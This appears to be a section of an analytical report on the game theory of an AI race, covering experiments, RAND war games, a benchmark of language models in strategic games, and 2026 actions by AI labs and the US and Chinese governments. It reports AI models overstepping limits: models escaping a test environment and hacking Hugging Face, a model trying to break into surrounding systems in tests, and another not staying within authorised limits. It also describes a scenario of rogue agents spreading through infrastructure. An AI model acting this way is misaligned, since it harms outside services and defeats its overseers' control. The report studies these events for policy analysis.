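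Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player can benefit from coming second. In the riskiest version of the game, a player who plays safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind and can expect 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8. States could not benefit this way if a loss of control harmed both winner and loser.

The researchers compared four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one after starting safe and the other after starting unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy, so neither ever plays unsafe. Real players' behaviour was far from this equilibrium. The researchers also modelled how successful strategies spread through a population. The model fits the data best when success has very little influence on which strategies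 spread, so much of what people did may have been close to random.

### From two pounds to national survival

The 100-point prize was worth £2, and no player could earn a bonus of more than £5. In the riskiest version, two players who always played safe could expect £1.18 each from the race, while two who always played unsafe could expect about 14 pence each. Some people would give up a pound for the fun of trying to win. A government that thought its country might be destroyed would presumably take more care, but it would also be more afraid of defeat, so it is hard to say which way the small stakes bias the result.

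The relative gaps between payoffs matter more than their absolute size, since multiplying every payoff by a billion would leave the players in the same game. In this experiment, those gaps favour racing. A player who always played safe against an unsafe rival could expect 5.4 points, and a setback left a player with zero, so losing was almost as bad as disaster. In the threshold models discussed earlier, a state that sees the outcomes this way needs the most assurance before it will pause. The experiment has no counterpart to Compton's view that doom is worse than defeat, because players could lose only what they had just earned.

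Experiments of this kind are better at testing how people respond to known payoffs than at finding out what the payoffs are. The players knew the value of the prize and the exact formula for the risk. Most of the dispute over the AI race is about those two quantities, so an experiment that fixes them in advance can't settle it. Players also had two minutes for each decision and nobody to consult, whereas a government has advisers and intelligence agencies, and usually more time.

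The tendency to match a rival is more likely to carry over, because people show it in many repeated games, including prisoner's dilemma experiments. It could make a pause last if both sides began with one, or equally keep a race going. But we can learn little from it about chicken, because in all three groups, a player who kept to one move did better against an always-unsafe rival by also playing unsafe.

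### Officials in invented crises

War games can bring in people who are closer to real decisions, although the stakes are imaginary. In Intelligence Rising, a long-running example, teams represent governments, including those of the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Three lead facilitators later drew lessons from the games played between September 2020 and July 2024 by answering a structured set of questions from an independent party. These lessons are the facilitators' judgements, not the results of a controlled test.

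TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team's decision is some evidence of how such people think under pressure, but the higher risk of war is a different kind of evidence because it came from the moderator and the design of the game.

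RAND has since run a larger series, and most of its published scenarios place the players in Washington. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports 52 sessions over about a year, based on nine scenarios. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six sessions of the scenario closest to a race. Players advised the American president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

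Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI work or hindering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. How seriously players considered measures that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of being first would be.

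This fits the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which the game depends on the same two judgements, how great the danger is and how valuable it is to be first. The sessions suggest that experienced people given the same briefing can disagree about both, so a government may not settle on how to rank the outcomes until its leader chooses between advisers. But all the participants played the American side, and nobody had to decide for Beijing whether to accept an offer of restraint, so the sessions could not test whether such an offer would have worked.

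*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND scenario, in which control has already been lost. Each two-hour session had 10 to 16 players, who needed no preparation. They first faced a huge cyberattack that the government could not trace. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

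Across the four sessions, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. Leaders could therefore mistake a real loss of control for an enemy attack in the days when they make their first decisions. This weakens the hope that an accident would frighten both governments into a pause, because a government that blamed its rival might retaliate first. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread widely. They wanted secure communications, backup systems and a plan in place before any crisis.

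Smith and colleagues present these exercises as a way to find out what officials would need to know and have ready, not as forecasts. Four or six sessions are too few for a forecast, and players can be bolder or more generous than they would be with lives at stake.

Serving officials have taken part in some exercises, but these are less informative about a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In its scenario, people used AI to create biological threats, so the danger came from misuse rather than from a system nobody could control. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the think tank CIGI co-hosted a day of scenarios. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges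 governments to act at once on the most challenging scenarios but calls its findings preliminary.

### Language models as players

*GT-HarmBench* puts language models in the place of the decision-makers in 1,535 scenarios based on a public catalogue of AI risks. The scenarios include 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

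The researchers tested 15 models, each playing against itself, and recorded how often each chose the action that was best for the two players combined. The table shows the results for four models and the average for all 15.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
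| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

On average, the models cooperated least in the prisoner's dilemma, where the incentive to defect is strongest. But cooperation varied much more between models than between games. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, the reverse of what one would expect from the payoffs. When the researchers paired different models, results were about 6 points worse on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

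These results are weak evidence of what governments would do. The models don't risk losing a country or answer to voters, and their choices reflect their training more than any state's interests. GPT-5.1 also matched the risks to games, wrote the scenarios and screened them, so the scenarios partly reflect how a language model depicts a strategic crisis. Two people checked a sample of 30 scenarios and agreed on the type of game in 26. The results also go out of date quickly, since providers withdrew two of the 15 models before the researchers could repeat their tests.

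If governments ask such models for advice, the advice may depend on how an official phrases the question. When the study's researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and gave only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time. An official might therefore get advice to race after entering one of the matrices from this literature, but advice to hold back after describing the same situation in words.

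The researchers also tested six models with remedies described in the prompt. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each player raised the share of socially best choices by 31 points. Contracts raised it by only 3 points overall, and in chicken they increased mutual crashes from 6 per cent to 38 per cent. Letting the players exchange messages first increased crashes to 26 per cent. The models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. An AI adviser that reasoned this way could recommend racing because a rival had promised to pause.

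## What governments and laboratories did in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 some leading AI companies slowed parts of their work, and the American and Chinese governments began talks about the dangers of AI. Their conduct is evidence of how they rank the outcomes, because players in different games respond differently to what their rivals do.

| Game | If the rival races | If the rival pauses | Other signs |
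|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Slows down without asking others to |
| Stag hunt | Races | Pauses | Offers to slow down if others do, and keeps its word |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | Races | Welcomes an agreement, then breaks it where nobody can see |
| Chicken | Pauses | Races | Refuses in public to yield |
| Deadlock | Races | Races | Has no interest in an agreement |

Few players saw a rival pause, so most of the evidence is about what they did while their rivals raced. That evidence can distinguish harmony and chicken from the other three games, but it can't distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. To tell those two apart, we have to look at how players treat promises.

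### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

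A second worry was Astra, a new model that had no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow the model's development until it had the safeguards its own rules require. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

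These pauses were partial and fairly short, and smaller-scale training and product work continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large training run on 28 August and planned to release Astra soon. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

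OpenAI slowed down while its rivals were free to carry on, and neither of its two posts makes the pause depend on what those rivals did. A company would do this in harmony, or in chicken if it had decided to yield. The cause of the pause fits as well, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and in the earlier model of added risk, only the harm from a player's own system can keep it out of a race. OpenAI also resumed when it thought its safeguards had caught up, which is close to pacing.

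However, OpenAI itself judged when that had happened. In one of its tests that imitated the conditions of the July incident, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The later trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a good result for one model may not carry over to the next.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", but it gave no total. A two-week delay is about 12 per cent of the four-month lead that leading models were recently estimated to have over open-weight ones. It would matter more against an American competitor only a few weeks behind.

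The new safeguards may eventually cause more delay than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the company had a fixed number of chips and monitored all its work, a year's work would take about ten weeks longer. The actual delay is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work, but it continues for as long as the safeguards are in place.

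A company's willingness to stop for two weeks doesn't show that it would stop for a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two weeks of repairs would spare a company an expected harm of 5, that ten more months of safety work would spare it another 5, and that it would lose 1 for each month it fell behind its rivals. The company would make the repairs whatever its rivals did, because it would lose at most 0.5. It would not stop for ten more months while its rivals raced, because it would lose 10 to avoid a harm of 5.

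If its rivals paused too, the company would lose no ground, and it would keep pausing as long as it stood to gain less than 5 by resuming before them. The short pause is therefore a harmony game, and the long one is a stag hunt. If the company could gain more than 5 by resuming first, the long pause would be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. In February 2026, it withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. According to the revised policy, as quoted by Axios, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

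In other words, Anthropic thinks that pausing alone could be worse than racing with everyone else (P is higher than S). This ordering is incompatible with harmony and chicken, at least for a long pause. The argument also depends on replaced risk, or on Anthropic having enough influence at the frontier to make others more careful.

Anthropic changed its policy openly, so this was not the secret cheating that a prisoner's dilemma predicts. But a company's promise gives its rivals little reason to pause if the company can rewrite it alone.

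In June, according to Axios, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development. A company would want such a pause in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did so on its own, only months after refusing to promise that it would.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined the two approaches in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but thought slowing down would require coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised to accept evaluators at OpenAI too, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

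Later that month, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. As Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

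The offer to let outside evaluators follow a company's internal research is better evidence of a stag hunt than the speeches are, because a company that planned to cheat would not want them there. The strength of that evidence depends on what the evaluators can see and whom they can tell.

Roytburg names Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as an industry leader who did not share Amodei and Altman's view. Yet in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. He wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A company, like a government, may therefore not have a single ranking of outcomes.

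### Other reasons for a company to slow down

OpenAI may have had motives other than fear of losing control. An attack by its models on other companies could lead to lawsuits and investigations. Much of the work during the pause went into isolating networks and limiting access, which also protects a company against hackers and the theft of its models. Announcing that a model was too capable for an ordinary release was also good advertising. The Trump administration was designing a process for evaluating models before release, so OpenAI had reason to look responsible. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

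Publicity alone is unlikely to explain OpenAI's two-week pause. By the time the company published its account of the pause, it had already resumed smaller-scale training and delayed an important product. But these facts don't show whether it was worried about its systems or about legal costs.

That difference matters for inferring how states would behave. If a company holds back because courts could make it pay for the damage, the law has given it the kind of private liability Tan proposes. No court could impose that liability on a powerful state. A government also fears defeat by a foreign rival, a much greater loss than a company suffers by falling behind a competitor. So even if OpenAI is in harmony over short pauses, the United States may not be.

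### Refusal in public, talks in private

President Trump's statements in September 2026 were the kind of refusal to yield expected in a game of chicken. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China held the same position.

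His officials were already negotiating. Roytburg reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York earlier that week. China's commerce ministry described this as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

Trump softened his refusal to control AI within a day of making it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A government playing chicken might well refuse in public and look for a way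 out in private, but the tactic Schelling described works only if the refusal is hard to take back.

Deadlock explains the September statements more simply, since Trump was also calling the danger a hoax. His November remark suggests that he was by then taking it somewhat more seriously, which could move the United States out of deadlock.

He was also under pressure at home. According to KJZZ, he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of increasing technology outages, and voters from both parties had opposed the unchecked growth of data centres at the midterm elections. He gave no details of the guardrails, and at the same press conference he promised to keep pushing for more data centres. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

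### Chinese leaders on human control

Xi has spoken about control more directly than Trump. At the White House, he said the two countries should make sure the "development of AI is always under human control". In Shenzhen, he told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

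These remarks show that Xi is willing to mention the danger in front of his main rival, but not how likely he thinks it is, and neither includes an offer to slow down. Roytburg points out that Xi's words at the White House closely resembled what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and that his words let Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

Such remarks are harder to interpret because China is a follower in AI. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also urged countries to use open-source AI. A follower gains from shared technology, and from any caution that slows the leader, whichever game it is playing. In September, one of Xi's main requests was that the United States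 loosen its controls on chips, which would help China move faster. A decision to hold back Chinese developers, to China's disadvantage, would be stronger evidence.

### Agreements that cost little

On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ little except in what they call the technology. Both governments expected another exchange by the end of November.

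In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his hope that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could encourage restraint more than the incident channel could, because it could shrink the saviour premium.

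Progress on the channel has been slow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the governments had agreed only in principle to explore such a mechanism, and that its scope was still unclear. The attack on Hugging Face would be a good test case, since it began inside an American company and hit outside services. Reporting such an event promptly would be much better evidence of good faith than attending a meeting, because the government would be admitting a weakness to its rival.

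Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding at the Shenzhen summit that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This concerns how states use AI, so both countries could keep the promise while developing more powerful systems as fast as possible.

States in a prisoner's dilemma would also be expected to break this kind of promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Any military that gains from speed has a reason to remove the human from the decision, and a rival would struggle to detect this.

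There is no sign that either state has broken the promise, but a breach would be hard to detect. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major.

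None of these agreements requires either country to develop AI more slowly. Two governments in deadlock could accept all of them, because a hotline and a dialogue reduce the risk of an accidental war without affecting the AI race.

### Chips and the American lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The restrictions are weak evidence about which game the two states are playing, even though they look like an attempt to win. In all five of the simple games, a state is better off if its rival pauses, whatever the state itself does, so it always has a reason to slow its rival down.

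The administration was divided over whether to sell chips to China. KJZZ reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had favoured sales, while Bessent took a harder line. After the summit, Bessent said China was placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, the United States will be less able to slow it down without an agreement.

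AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, on the day Trump announced the guardrails, Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. He called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. Like most American statements about the danger of losing, this suggests that P is higher than S, but he did not say what the United States would do if China stopped.
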